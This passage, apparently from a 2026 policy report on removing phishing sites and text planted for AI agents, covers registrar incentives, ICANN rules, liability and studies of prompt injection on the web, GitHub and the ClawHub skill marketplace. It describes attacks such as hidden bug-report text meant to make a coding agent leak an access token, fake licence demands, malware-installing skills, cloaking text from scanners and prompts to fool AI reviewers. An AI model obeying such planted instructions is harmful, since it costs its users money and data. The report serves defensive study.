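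Moving also costs money, but often very little. Even at the higher Chinese price, a domain cost about $10, while Moore and Clayton's estimate assumed a loss of $572 per phishing victim. Spammers avoided the higher price by switching to a cheaper domain ending. The cost matters more to a criminal who has to replace hundreds of domains before any produces a victim.

Moving hurt DDoS services more than it would hurt phishers, because DDoS services depend on customers who know where to find them. A phisher can put the new address in the next email and reach just as many people. The 80% to 90% drop in visits is therefore a poor guide to what would happen after the takedown of a fake billing page. It is more relevant to sellers of phishing kits, who also need customers to find and trust them. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* (2025), a blog post about the Cambridge research, argues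 that it would be a win if DDoS services lost their casual users and kept only committed criminals.

All of these studies measured one extra intervention while hosts and registrars continued their ordinary takedowns, so they don't show what would happen if those takedowns stopped. Criminals could then keep using the same pages for weeks, and a page that stays at one address might be more useful to them than a series of short-lived ones. A failed crackdown on one supplier is therefore weak evidence against routine takedowns.

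Taking down a fake billing page can leave AI agents that check a blocklist less safe. Once the page is on the list, these agents are already protected from it. If the host then removes the page and the criminal opens a replacement on a new domain, the agents face a page that no list yet includes. People and agents without a blocklist still benefit from the removal. Hosts would most help those with and without blocklists by removing pages before they are blocklisted.

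## Whether registrars and agent developers have reason to act

Hosts, registrars and agent developers can all reduce deception, but the work costs money, and their willingness to spend it depends partly on who would otherwise bear the loss. A host that deletes a phishing page early, or a registrar that turns a criminal away, mostly protects strangers who will never pay for its service. A deceived agent, however, usually harms the developer's own customer.

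### What a registrar earns from a criminal

Domain names sell on thin margins. Registries drive sales by cutting the wholesale price of new names or paying rebates to registrars that meet sales targets (Interisle, 2026). Registrars may pass the savings on, often for the first year only, and charge more at renewal. In 2025 some registrars sold .com names for less than half the usual wholesale price of $10.26, and some names under other endings cost as little as $0.49. A registrar can afford to lose money on the first year if enough customers renew or buy hosting and email.

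Criminals rarely renew domain names, so each name they buy earns the registrar very little, but they buy enough names to make up for it. Interisle estimates that 88% of the blocklisted names sold in 2025 came from bulk purchases of at least ten names. In the largest purchase, someone bought 10,848 .bond names in just over five hours.

Interisle also infers that criminals often pay with real money. Registrars can get refunds from registries for names they cancel soon after a sale, and they would presumably claim far more refunds if most payments were fraudulent. Nosyk and colleagues suspect that stolen cards help explain why some phishers buy expensive names, such as usps.bar at $69. Nobody has measured how common either kind of payment is.

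A registrar might not check its buyers' identities because doing so could lose it money. Suppose it sells one domain name each to 100 people, ten of them criminals, and earns 50 cents per sale. Checking identities would cost $1 per buyer and drive away two honest customers, each worth $10 over several years. The registrar would lose $125: $100 for the checks, $20 in honest business and $5 in sales to criminals. If the checks also saved $30 in handling complaints, it would still be $95 worse off.

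Preventing one person from falling victim to phishing would save $572, by the estimate Moore and Clayton used in 2007. That is six times the registrar's loss, but the registrar would receive none of it. The victims' losses are a negative externality, a cost that a business deal imposes on people outside it. The public would gain less if the criminals bought their domain names elsewhere, as spammers did after the .cn price rise.

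### How many new domains criminals buy

Of the 85 million domains created under generic endings in 2025, 8.5 million (10%) had appeared on blocklists by 18 May 2026. Interisle judges that criminals registered about 98% of those names themselves instead of breaking into someone else's site.

Interisle's widely repeated figure of 20% is a projection. Interisle first assumes that blocklists will add another 2% of the year's names by the end of 2026, because some criminals hold names for months before using them. That brings the total to about 10.1 million. Interisle then adds two unlisted names for every three listed ones, a ratio ICANN researchers found by looking for other names in the same batches, which raises the total to 16.8 million.

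The second step matters most. Interisle's searches under four domain endings found 38% to 63% more names than the blocklists had, while its projection used 67%. The lower rates would give a total of roughly 16% to 19% of new names. Neither these rates nor the 67% figure comes from a random sample of the whole market, so the 10% is much more reliable than the estimates based on it.

The study's sponsors were the Anti-Phishing Working Group, the Coalition for Online Accountability, DomainTools, Meta, Spamhaus and SURBL. Three of them supply blocklists that Interisle counted.

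Five registrars sold half of the blocklisted names, but for different reasons.

| Registrar | Names sold in 2025 and later blocklisted | Share of its new names |
|---|---|---|
| Dynadot | 1,029,018 | 21.0% |
| Gname | 997,771 | 40.2% |
| NameCheap | 816,805 | 8.0% |
| NameSilo | 621,268 | 20.5% |
| GoDaddy | 586,799 | 4.7% |

GoDaddy is on the list mainly because it is the largest registrar. Gname sold a fifth as many new names, but a far higher share of them were blocklisted. At NICENIC, a smaller registrar, 87.6% were blocklisted. A registrar with a rate like that would lose most of its new sales if it turned criminals away, while GoDaddy would lose very few.

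Registries have a similar incentive because they want to show growth. In January 2025, the number of generic domains rose by 408,000 after deletions, but it would have fallen without the 723,000 names created that month that were later blocklisted.

Renewal rates are another clue to who is buying domains. Owners renew about three-quarters of .com and .net domains each year, but only 0.5% of .bond domains were renewed in 2025. Of the .bond domains created that year, 30% had appeared on blocklists. A low renewal rate does not prove abuse. Only 5.3% of .autos domains were renewed, yet only 5.4% of new .autos domains had appeared on blocklists.

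A registry can also grow by selling cheap names without attracting criminals on the same scale. The .xyz top-level domain almost doubled in size in 2025, and 3.8% of its new names were blocklisted. Interisle could not tell what the .xyz registry had done differently.

### What attracts phishers to a registrar

Nosyk and colleagues looked for the features that phishers prefer. They took 14,474 domains that criminals had bought for phishing and counted how many came from each combination of registrar and ending, such as NameSilo and .top. There were 1,066 combinations. The researchers then fitted a regression, a statistical model that estimates how the count varies with each feature while holding the others constant:

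ln(expected malicious domains) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β₁₄x₁₄

Each *x* is a feature, such as the price or whether the registrar accepts cryptocurrency. Raising a feature by one unit multiplies the expected count by e^β. For automated access, which lets a customer's software register domains or open accounts, β was about 1.61, so combinations with this feature had about five times as many malicious domains (reported as 401% more).

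| Feature | Malicious domains, other features held constant |
|---|---|
| Automated access | 401% more |
| Free web hosting | 88% more |
| Each dollar of discount | 49% more |
| Cryptocurrency accepted | 30% more |
| Each dollar off the registration price | 6.6% more |
| Restrictions on who may register | 63% fewer |
| Phone or email checked before the sale | 70% fewer |
| Free security certificates | 81% fewer |
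| Longer time until removal | Almost no difference |

The 49% figure applies to discounts, though Interisle, the study's own abstract and others often quote it as the effect of a lower price. In this model, a $5 lower registration price is associated with about 40% more malicious domains, while a $5 discount is associated with about seven times as many. A registry that wanted to deter phishers might therefore do better to end its promotions than to raise its ordinary price.

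None of these figures shows that changing a feature would change the amount of phishing. The 1,066 combinations came from only 31 registrars, and NameSilo alone had sold 40% of the malicious domains. A registrar usually offers the same automated access and applies the same contact checks across everything it sells, so the study has far fewer than 1,066 independent comparisons of these features. If phishers choose NameSilo for other reasons, the results could wrongly attribute that to its features.

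The certificate result is a good reason for caution. Browsers warn visitors about sites without certificates, so phishers want certificates, and offering them for free should not drive phishers off. Registrars that offer free certificates probably differ in some other way that the model does not measure.

The model also leaves out a registrar's size. A large registrar is more likely to offer automated access and will sell more names to everyone, including phishers. Nosyk and colleagues partly addressed this with a second model, which compared the malicious domains with 15,400 legitimate ones. In that model, automated access and contact checks no longer made a clear difference. Each dollar of discount still raised the odds that a domain was malicious by 1.3%, and restrictions lowered the odds by about 19%. These effects are much smaller than those in the first model, but they are better evidence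 of what attracts phishers in particular.

ICANN, which funded the research, also warns in *Insights and Clarifications on the INFERMAL Study* (2025) that the 401% figure is a correlation and not a standalone cause. It notes that Denmark's .dk and China's .cn both require proof of identity, yet .dk has little abuse while .cn remains among the most abused national domains. How well a registry checks identity may matter as much as whether it checks at all.

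The finding about removal speed is also limited because the study left out domains that nobody suspended within a month. Its model therefore compares fast registrars with slightly slower ones and cannot show whether phishers prefer registrars that never act. The sample also leaves out Gname and NICENIC, which ranked third and fourth for malicious domains in the study's wider data, because the researchers had no pricing data for them.

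Even so, the study suggests a few changes registrars could test. For example, they could limit automated access to customers they know, which ICANN thinks would do little harm to legitimate business. GoDaddy has since restricted parts of its automated service to customers with a minimum number of domains or a paid subscription, but Nosyk and colleagues did not know whether this had reduced abuse.

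### Who asks for a site's removal

Registrars and hosts often wait for a complaint, so removal also depends on whether someone has a reason to complain. In *The Impact of Incentives on Notice and Take-down*, Moore and Clayton (2008) compared how long different kinds of illegal or fraudulent sites stayed up. They found that the motivation of the person requesting removal affected this more than the law or the attacker's technology did.

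| Kind of site | Who sought removal | Mean lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing pages on free hosting, known to the impersonated company | The company | 4.3 hours |
| Similar pages unknown to the company | No one on the company's behalf | 115 hours |
| Fake escrow agents | Volunteers | 222 hours |
| Sites recruiting people to move stolen money | Mostly volunteers, as a low priority | 308 hours |
| Sites with child sexual abuse images | Hotlines and police | 719 hours |
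| Illegal pharmacies on rotating machines | Apparently no one | 1,371 hours |

Child sexual abuse images are illegal in almost every country, yet sites carrying them stayed up for a month on average. The UK hotline passed reports on foreign sites to the authorities in the country concerned and did not contact the hosts itself, while banks and their contractors wrote directly to the hosts of phishing sites anywhere in the world. Technology explains less of the difference in how long sites lasted, since phishers and online pharmacies both used networks of rotating hijacked machines, but the pharmacies' domains lasted 14 times as long.

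Two recruitment scams in October 2007 came close to a natural experiment. Criminals first impersonated a real firm, Draper Investment Company, on seven domains, and all seven disappeared together within 62 hours. They then reused the same design for an invented firm, Cronos Investment. The Cronos sites lasted an average of 214 hours, probably because there was no real firm to object.

An agent looking for a cheaper electricity supplier faces the same gap. A real supplier has a reason to find and complain about a page that impersonates it, but if a criminal invents a supplier, the first person with a reason to complain may be a customer who has already paid.

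Banks also neglected threats that they shared. Moore and Clayton found that banks and their takedown companies left the recruitment sites alone. These sites helped criminals launder money stolen from many banks' customers, but no bank could be sure that removing one would help it more than its competitors.

Competition between takedown companies caused further delays. For *The Consequence of Non-Cooperation in the Fight Against Phishing* (2008), Moore and Clayton compared lists of phishing sites from several sources over six months. Moore told *Harvard Magazine* that the company a bank had hired to protect it was unaware of more than a third of the pages impersonating the bank. Another company often knew about them but had no contract with that bank and did not pass on the addresses.

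Light Blue Touchpaper's *Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing* reports that a phishing site lasted about five days longer if the company responsible for removing it never learned of it, and two days longer if the company learned late. The researchers estimated that these delays put an extra $326 million a year at risk. The figure covers only two companies' lists and relies on the researchers' rough 2007 model of victims, so it gives little more than a sense of scale.

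Eric Olson of Cyveillance, a takedown company, replied that forced sharing would make matters worse. He argued that finding phishing sites takes expensive staff and technology, and that a company forced to give its findings to weaker rivals would stop investing or leave the business. Moore proposed in *How can we co-operate to tackle phishing?*, on Light Blue Touchpaper, that companies pool their lists and pay one another a finder's fee. If company A found 200 sites attacking B's clients and B found 100 attacking A's, B would pay A for the extra 100.

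Readers also objected that a dishonest company could create fake phishing sites and collect the fee for finding them. An employee of another takedown company, PhishLabs, pointed out that many takedown companies get their data from internet providers whose contracts forbid sharing it. The Anti-Phishing Working Group's shared list now does part of what Moore wanted, but the delays between blocklists suggest that the problem persists.

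### What ICANN requires

Contracts can give a registrar a reason to act when its customers give it none. Before ICANN's April 2024 rules on phishing and similar abuses, registrars had to respond to complaints, but their contracts with ICANN were unclear about what they had to do and how quickly.

ICANN's compliance staff opened 192 investigations in the first six months of the new rules, which led to the suspension of more than 2,700 domains. That is far fewer than the millions of domains Interisle counted, although registrars also suspend many domains without pressure from ICANN. In July 2024, ICANN formally notified the .top registry that it was in breach, partly over its handling of phishing reports. The next year, buyers registered 1.79 million .top domains that later appeared on blocklists, more than under any other ending except .com. These made up 34.6% of new .top domains.

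The breach notice may still have improved how the registry handled complaints. The 2024 rules mainly govern what a company does once it has evidence against a domain, and they don't stop it from selling the same buyer another domain right away.

An ICANN working group is considering a rule that would narrow this gap by requiring a registrar that acts against one domain to look for others registered by the same buyer. On the group's mailing list, Eberhard Lisse gave the example of a criminal who uses govnaa.top in an attack and also owns govbw.top. The current contract requires the registrar to act against the first domain but does not, by itself, require action against the second. Registrars are well placed to link the two because they can see the buyer's payment details, contact details and network address, most of which outsiders cannot see.

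The rule would have limits. FUNNULL split its purchases between registrars, so each one would find only the names it had sold. The rule would also apply only after someone reported the first domain, which could be too late for agents that open a link within minutes.

ICANN plans to introduce new generic domain endings from 2027. Interisle expects that the new registries will compete on price, as many did after earlier expansions, and that low prices will attract more criminals unless the rules change. But some registries see a business reason to avoid this. When Nominet, which runs .uk, launched a recent growth plan, it said it did not want registrations that "spike initially but then fall away or fuel domain abuse".

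### How the industry and its defenders reply

Registries and other critics dispute how much of this activity is criminal. When the working group discussed Interisle's report in June 2026, Chris Disspain of Identity Digital pointed out that Meta had sponsored it. Identity Digital has its own stake, since it runs 12 of the 20 generic endings with the highest shares of blocklisted names.

Farzaneh Badii made a more substantial objection in the same discussion, arguing that ICANN should not treat new rules as urgent on the basis of data that outsiders cannot fully audit, because overreach could make people lose access to domains. She quoted Karl Auerbach, who compared registering a name to buying a glass cutter, as distinct from using one in a burglary. Auerbach considered a blocklist entry hearsay, useful for deciding which names to investigate but not as proof.

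One of Interisle's cases supports this objection. A single customer registered at least 350,000 .bond names through the registrar Key-Systems, apparently for an advertising network that unrelated criminals then used to spread malware. Interisle's total of malicious registrations probably includes many of these names, even though the buyer may not have intended the attacks. Lisse also found the report unhelpful but thought its method for finding related domains could be useful.

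The choice of blocklists makes an even bigger difference. For November 2025, Interisle counted 299,369 phishing domains, while the NetBeacon Institute, which also tracks domain abuse but uses fewer lists, counted 28,076. Interisle's market figures also include everything listed by Spamhaus and SURBL, such as fake shops and investment scams, while ICANN's contracts cover a narrower set of abuses.

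ICANN therefore does not require registrars to act on many of the names in Interisle's total. A fake shop that has taken payment from a user's agent may fall outside the contractual definition of phishing unless it also steals account details or imitates a real company. Registrars can still suspend its domain under their own terms, and some do.

### Who pays when an agent is deceived

In the simplest case, the agent's user loses the money. Developers have a stronger reason to act than registrars because that user may cancel their subscription. But developers do not automatically share the loss, and the law treats similar deceptions differently depending on how the money leaves the account.

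Suppose the agent enters a credit card number on the fake billing page and the criminal later uses it to buy things. In the United States, the Truth in Lending Act limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. The bank or the shops bear the rest of the loss, and the developer does not have to pay anything.

Now suppose the agent itself sends money from the user's bank account to the criminal. The US Electronic Fund Transfer Act protects consumers against unauthorised transfers, but generally not against transfers by someone they have given access to the account. Congress wrote the law in 1978, long before people could delegate such tasks to software. A bank could argue that the user authorised whatever the agent did, and the user could reply that the task never included paying a criminal.

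British users have more protection. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse most consumers who are tricked into sending a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost. The rules exclude card payments. They also allow banks to refuse customers who were grossly negligent, and a bank might try to argue that this includes leaving an agent unsupervised. The rules place no share of the loss on the agent's developer.

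Contracts usually protect the developer further. OpenAI's terms for US consumers, for example, have capped its liability at $100 or the past year's fees, whichever is greater. Unlike large business customers, someone paying $20 a month cannot negotiate better terms.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive will make it easier to claim compensation from software developers, though not for most of these losses. It treats software as a product, so an injured consumer doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and covers injury, damage to property and the destruction of personal data. It does not cover purely financial losses, such as a payment to a fake electricity company.

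Some of the harm also falls on people who never chose the agent. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' test, a deceived agent sent job applicants' details to an outsider. The applicants had no contract with the developer and could not have switched to a safer product, so for harm like this the developer's incentives are much closer to the registrar's.

### Whether buyers can recognise a robust agent

Competition would reward robust agents if buyers could recognise them. A user can find out in an afternoon how quickly an agent books a hotel, but is unlikely to see how it handles a skilled attacker. Suppose each user's agent encounters one hostile page a month. An agent that falls for 1% of them would last about eight years on average before its first failure, and one that falls for 5% would last 20 months. Most people who tried both for a month would see neither fail.

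An agent that refuses to pay a genuine bill annoys its user immediately, so a developer who relies on users' complaints will hear more about unnecessary refusals than about rare thefts. After a theft, the user may blame the fake website or the bank and never learn that another agent would have noticed the wrong address.

The economist George Akerlof described this kind of market in 1970, using the example of used cars. If buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, they won't pay extra for a good one, and sellers of good cars leave the market. The comparison is not exact, because AI developers have other reasons to invest in security, such as their reputation and their business customers. But it may help explain why several companies released AI browsers without most of the phishing protection that ordinary browsers already had.

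Published test scores are only a partial remedy. A developer could make the same defence look practical or useless by choosing the test, as CaMeL's opposite results on AgentDojo and *AgentDyn* show. A low attack success rate is also difficult to interpret if the buyer doesn't know how hard the testers tried to break the agent. A useful comparison would put competing agents through the same attacks and report how many legitimate tasks each completed. Testers would also have to repeat it after updates, because a new model or tool can change the result.

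Banks may be better placed than individual users to make this comparison. A bank that reimburses fraud victims sees losses across thousands of customers and has a financial reason to reduce them. If each payment were labeled with the agent that made it, the bank could see which agents lost the most money to fraud. It could then require users to confirm those agents' payments to new recipients, or refuse the agents' payments altogether, much as card networks used their power over the banks that served spammers.

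## Whether content aimed at agents can be removed as phishing sites are

Even a host with good reason to act needs something to remove and a way to see it. A phishing site has a web address and a page that anyone can screenshot and report. Some attacks on agents are like this, but others are a single invisible sentence on a site whose owner has done nothing wrong.

### How much planted text is on the web

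For *AI threats in the wild* (April 2026), Google searched for instructions aimed at AI agents in Common Crawl, a public archive that copies 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. Software picked out pages with phrases typical of such instructions, Google's Gemini model judged the purpose of each passage, and people checked the results. Malicious instructions rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no totals, so the rise could mean dozens of new cases or thousands. Most of the instructions were crude, and Google saw little sign that attackers had adopted the more advanced methods researchers had published.

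Khodayari and Acharya searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 archive, for 3,963 phrases and checked the matches in context. With results from two services that scan internet-connected machines, they found 15,387 planted instructions. In the archive alone, about eight pages in a million contained them, and those pages belonged to only 285 websites. One takedown company could contact that many owners, but site operators had written about 80% of all the instructions themselves, for many different reasons.

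| Apparent aim | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Spoil an AI system's output, for example with random numbers | 8,469 |
| Protect personal information or copyrighted work | 4,093 |
| Expose automated visitors | 3,096 |
| Replace the system's task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Run a destructive command | 157 |
| Reveal secrets | 13 |

Some instructions have more than one aim, so the rows overlap. Only about 1% were attempts to run destructive commands or extract secrets. Promotion can also hurt an agent's user if it leads the agent to a scam. Khodayari and Acharya classify spoiling the output as an attack, but a site owner might do it to deter companies from copying the site. Google found a page that sends AI visitors to an endless stream of text and classifies this as deterrence.

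Unit 42 found a more alarming mix in data from its own security products. Attempts to destroy data made up 14.2% of cases, and attempts to get past automated content checks 9.5%. Even there, the largest group (28.6%) only tried to make an AI system produce irrelevant output. One blogger, for example, hid a request to repeat the word "cabbage" five million times.

All of these searches miss some attacks. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and anything behind a login. A phrase list won't catch an instruction written like an ordinary business message, the kind OpenAI considers most effective.

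### Telling an attack from a legitimate instruction

The newest large count covers GitHub, where programmers store and discuss code. Many projects there use agents to sort bug reports and review proposed changes, and these agents read text that anyone with an account can post. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched 142.7 million bug reports, proposed changes and comments for text that GitHub doesn't display but an agent receives, and found 2,281 hidden passages written for AI systems.

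Wording alone could not show which of these were attacks. A project may instruct its own agent to skip a certain bug report, but an outsider who writes the same instruction may be trying to get past a security check. Nakibly and Babo therefore defined an attack as text that tries to turn someone else's agent against that person's interests.

| Use of the hidden text | Passages | Share |
|---|---|---|
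| A project coordinating its own agents | 1,519 | 67% |
| Steering what an AI system writes, such as the language of its reviews | 374 | 16% |
| Restricting agents or asking them to identify themselves | 345 | 15% |
| Attack | 43 | 2% |

The rate was one attack in about 3.3 million items. The share of new bug reports and proposed changes containing hidden text for AI systems more than doubled between June and September 2026. Projects leaving text for their own agents drove that growth. Attacks showed no clear trend, with 15 in June, 11 of them from a single account, and 4 in September.

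To judge a planted instruction, a host may need to know who wrote it, whose agent will read it and what that agent is supposed to do.

### Who could remove each kind

| Where the text is | Who could remove it | Can they see it? | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker's own domain | Registrar or host | Yes, in the page's code | Security companies have published addresses but no removal figures |
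| A stranger's comment or advert on a legitimate site | Site owner or platform | Yes, in the site's own records | No separate figures |
| Email | Mail provider or the recipient's employer | Yes, with automated filters | No figures |
| A code repository | The project or GitHub | Yes, in the raw text | Attacked projects had removed 1 of 43 attacks |
| A marketplace for agent skills | The marketplace | Yes, in the package it distributes | Platforms removed all 157 skills in one set of reports, but attackers republish copies |

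Attacks hosted on the attacker's own domain come closest to phishing. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a fake documentation page for a software library. Its operator had filled it with search terms so that agents looking for help would find it. Hidden text presented a $3 licence fee as the way to fix an error. People who opened the page saw the same demand for payment, so they could have reported it. The operator had ten GitHub repositories, each linked to a similar site. In a separate case, a site imitated the cryptocurrency service DeBank and used hidden text to present itself as the service's official address.

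A registrar could treat the DeBank imitation as ordinary phishing, but the fake licence is more like the fake shops that may fall outside ICANN's rules. Payment companies could act on the licence page more easily than a registrar, because they can close an account for fraud without deciding what the hidden text means. The page took cards through Stripe, and Unit 42 lists two Stripe links and one PayPal link from the sites it found. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint also found one instruction built around a PayPal payment and another around a Stripe link. Banks were a similar bottleneck for spammers in 2010. But the licence page also accepted cryptocurrency, so closing its Stripe account would not have stopped every payment.

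Comments like the one on the power company's billing page are rare in the web data. Khodayari and Acharya attribute 1.4% of the instructions to comments and similar posts, and about 20% to other third-party material such as job adverts. The true share from comments may be higher, since the archive leaves out most social media sites. The power company could find such a comment in its own database even if the page hid it from visitors.

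When Khodayari and Acharya reloaded the pages in January 2026, about a third of the instructions embedded in ordinary page elements were gone. Some had disappeared because job listings expired or forms were redesigned, so the disappearances are weak evidence that anyone complained. Archived copies showed that 66% of the affected pages had contained planted text a year earlier.

That 66% exaggerates how long planted text usually lasts. Suppose people plant equal numbers of instructions that stay up for one week and for two years. A search on any day will find about 104 of the long-lasting ones for every short-lived one. To measure how long instructions stay up, researchers would have to follow new ones from the day they appeared, as Moore and Clayton followed phishing sites from the day they were reported.

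None of these counts covers email. A mail provider can scan messages on arrival and delete copies from the mailboxes it runs, but outside researchers can't search private mail as they search the web.

### What happened to the attacks on GitHub

One of the attacks appeared in July 2026 as a bug report for Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent. The part visible to the project's staff described a crash. The hidden part was written to make the project's own agent for spotting duplicate reports leak an access token, a kind of password for software.

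On 10 November 2026, Nakibly and Babo rechecked all 43 attacks. Thirty-four were intact, one had changed and eight were gone. The attacker's own account had deleted seven of those eight. Only one attacked project, Microsoft's Wassette, had removed the text.

A shortage of staff doesn't seem to explain why the attacks stayed online. Nineteen of them targeted projects run by Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic, and 18 of those were still online. Maintainers had closed some of the bug reports, which marks them as finished but leaves the text readable by any agent. They may have seen no harm in text that had failed to fool their agent. Some of the attacks were probably security research, since six sent data to services that researchers often use to prove an attack works.

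Deletion would often have come too late to protect the main target, because thirty-nine of the attacks were in new bug reports, which a sorting agent may read immediately. Removing the text would still protect agents that read the report later, including agents used by visitors who have never heard of the attack.

### The ClawHub clean-up

Removal seems most likely to work on marketplaces for agent skills. A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with programs attached, that shows an agent how to do a task. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, became very popular in early 2026, and its users share skills on a public marketplace called ClawHub. Because the marketplace distributes every skill, it can inspect each one before anyone installs it and withdraw it from everyone at once.

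Attacks began before much of that inspection was in place. OpenSourceMalware's *clawdbot skills ganked your crypto* dates the start of the first wave to 27 January 2026, when someone published a fake trading bot. The researchers saw no evidence that ClawHub was scanning skills, even though many of the malicious instructions were in plain text in the first paragraph.

On 1 February, the security company Koi Security disclosed that it had audited all 2,857 skills on the marketplace and found 341 malicious ones. Of these, 335 came from a single campaign, according to Underhill's *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw’s ClawHub* (2026). *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that by 5 February another security team had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677.

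ClawHub could remove much of the malicious content quickly because so few accounts were behind the attack. But the attackers could easily replace those accounts, because publishing required only a text file and an account more than a week old. ClawHub did not check publishers' identities, so it could not have told the twelve accounts from honest newcomers in advance.

The counts also depend on how researchers define and count malicious skills. *ClawdPwned* judged 49 of 2,556 skills likely to be malicious, while Koi later raised its count to 824 as the marketplace grew, according to *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026). A *Technical Report* (2026) on threats from agent skills warns that attackers republish the same skill under new names or accounts, and it counts each copy separately. In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) removed duplicates from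 a set of 703 malicious skills, leaving 193.

*MalSkillBench* (2026), the source of those 703 skills, reports that 86% of them worked by asking the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite first. When the prerequisite is hosted on an outside server, defenders have two things to remove, the skill on ClawHub and that server.

In a later report covering February to May 2026, Unit 42 found that the skills from the early campaigns were gone from the marketplace or marked as malicious. But a server from those campaigns was still running more than three months after the first disclosure, and new skills were using it to deliver malware. Because the server stayed up, attackers needed to replace only the listings. Shutting down a malware server is ordinary takedown work and has little to do with AI.

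ClawHub added checks as it grew. From February to May it relied mainly on VirusTotal, which combines the results of many malware scanners, and on a scanner called ClawScan. In June it announced that NVIDIA would help too. Researchers had also warned that attackers could register skill names that AI models tend to invent (*Beware of Agentic Botnets*, 2026). ClawHub replied on 16 May that a malicious skill would still have to get past its reviews, scans and download controls, but that it was considering reserving high-risk names. Reserving them would be similar to refusing to register look-alike domains.

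Meanwhile, the number of skills to check on ClawHub nearly doubled, from 33,399 in March to 65,175 on 22 June, as Xiong and Zhang (2026) found in *After the Party*. Users did little of the checking, since 78% of the skills had neither a star nor a comment. ClawHub's three scanners gave conflicting results for 38% of the skills they had all assessed.

Xiong and Zhang also had two people review a sample of skills without seeing the scanners' verdicts. The scanners had each flagged between 22% and 61% of the skills the reviewers thought needed a closer look. These rates apply to a pool of only 276 skills, and a skill could need a closer look without being malicious.

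*Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) identified 157 malicious skills among 98,380, and marketplaces removed all of them after its researchers reported them. The paper treats the removals as independent confirmation of its findings. But when Yang and colleagues re-examined the 157, they judged 95 malicious, 34 benign, and the rest risky or unclear. The marketplaces may have deleted whatever the researchers reported without checking it, as some web hosts do with takedown requests.

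*MalSkills* (2026) found 400 malicious skills among 150,108 in seven marketplaces. Of these, 262 were in three marketplaces that already claimed to run security checks. Withdrawing a skill does not by itself delete the copies people have already installed, a limit that phishing takedowns don't have.

### When people can't see what the agent saw

People don't see hidden text, so they can't report it. Khodayari and Acharya found that 87% of planted instructions were invisible to visitors. Over half of the affected pages carried them in HTTP headers, which a server sends before the page and browsers don't display.

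Suppose the planted comment on the power company's site is invisible and an agent obeys it. The user later sees a strange payment and checks the billing page. The page looks normal, so the user may blame the agent or the bank.

Some attackers leave the text visible. This was the most common method in Unit 42's data, at 37.8% of cases, though some of the visible text was in page footers that people rarely read.

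An attacker can go further and send the hostile text only to agents. Phishing sites already show different pages to visitors from different countries, and a site might recognise an agent by its network address or its browser's behaviour. An inspector who read the page's entire code would then find nothing, and neither would a search of Common Crawl, which holds only what each site sent to the archive's crawler. The studies above therefore can't show how common this is. Unit 42 did find a related trick, in which a page assembled its hidden instructions after a delay so that a quick scan would miss them.

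The agent may have the missing evidence. If its software keeps a copy of what the agent read, the developer could send a host the exact text, the page's address and the time the agent read it. Hosts and registrars would have to accept this in place of a screenshot, and the developer would have to remove private details, such as the user's account number. The reports would also have to be automatic, because most users would not know there was anything to report.

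### Can scanners take the place of human reports?

Supporters of removal reply that scanners can read whatever agents read. Hidden text on GitHub was easy to find. Nakibly and Babo's software processed about 4,300 items a second on one laptop-class machine, fast enough to scan all 142.7 million in about nine hours. Hiding the text made it easier to find, because only 3.4% of items contained any hidden text after the software filtered out routine markers.

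Searching for suspicious phrases worked much worse. In one month of GitHub data, 116 of the 123 candidates it found were false alarms, many of them from programmers discussing prompt injection.

The harder part was deciding which hidden text was hostile. After two AI models had screened the hidden text and software had removed standard templates, 1,019 items still had the label "attack", but only 32 were attacks. If GitHub had automatically deleted all 1,019, it would have removed about 31 other items for every attack. It would also have missed 11 attacks that the models had labelled as something else.

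People had to review 5,251 items to sort these out. A company of GitHub's size could afford to do that for a year's worth of posts, but someone would still have to take responsibility for it, and the large companies whose projects were attacked mostly left the text in place.

Marketplaces face the same problem with false alarms. The best marketplace scanner that Yang and colleagues tested missed 4.9% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 17.8% of benign ones. If a marketplace had 10,000 skills and 20 were malicious, roughly the rate in the large surveys, this scanner would catch about 19 of the 20 but also flag about 1,780 harmless skills.

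Many of the false alarms come from skills that do something sensitive for a good reason, such as a password manager that reads passwords. On ClawHub, NVIDIA's scanner advised against installing 45.8% of the skills it had assessed. Users will probably learn to ignore a warning that appears so often. Some large marketplaces have no scanner, including SkillsMP, which lists more than four million skill files.

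Attackers also write instructions for the scanners. Unit 42 found a scam advert for "military" glasses whose page contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it. It knows of no confirmed case of this working on a real advertising platform. On GitHub, eight of the 43 attacks tried to forge the decision of an agent, such as one that screens incoming reports. A platform that uses language models to clean up its content therefore needs models that resist deception too. If a scanner has no passwords and can't spend money, being fooled will at worst make it let a bad page through.

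A platform can also leave the text in place and keep agents from receiving it. GitHub already strips hidden comments from what its cloud coding agent reads. This blocks the kind of attack that Nakibly and Babo found, but it also blocks the hidden notes that projects write for their own agents. Nakibly and Babo recommend filtering by author, so that an agent receives hidden text from a project's members but not from outsiders. GitHub can apply this rule because it knows who posted each comment, and the power company could apply it to its billing page. The rule doesn't help against a fake site, because the attacker owns the site.

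## Whether agents stay robust when attackers adapt

Some hostile text will get past every host, scanner and filter, and the agent then has to resist it alone. Several agent defences had attack success rates close to zero in published tests. Those rates can mislead when the testers used a fixed list of attacks, because an attacker can rewrite a failed attack and try again.

### Why fixed tests overstate robustness

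The attack success rate in a fixed test is an average over the attacks on the list, but an attacker needs only one that works. Suppose there are 1,000 ways to word the planted comment on the power company's billing page, and the agent has learned to ignore 990 of them. A test that used 100 of those 990 would give an attack success rate of 0%. An attacker who tried all 1,000 in random order would need about 91 tries on average to find one that works, and could then use it again.

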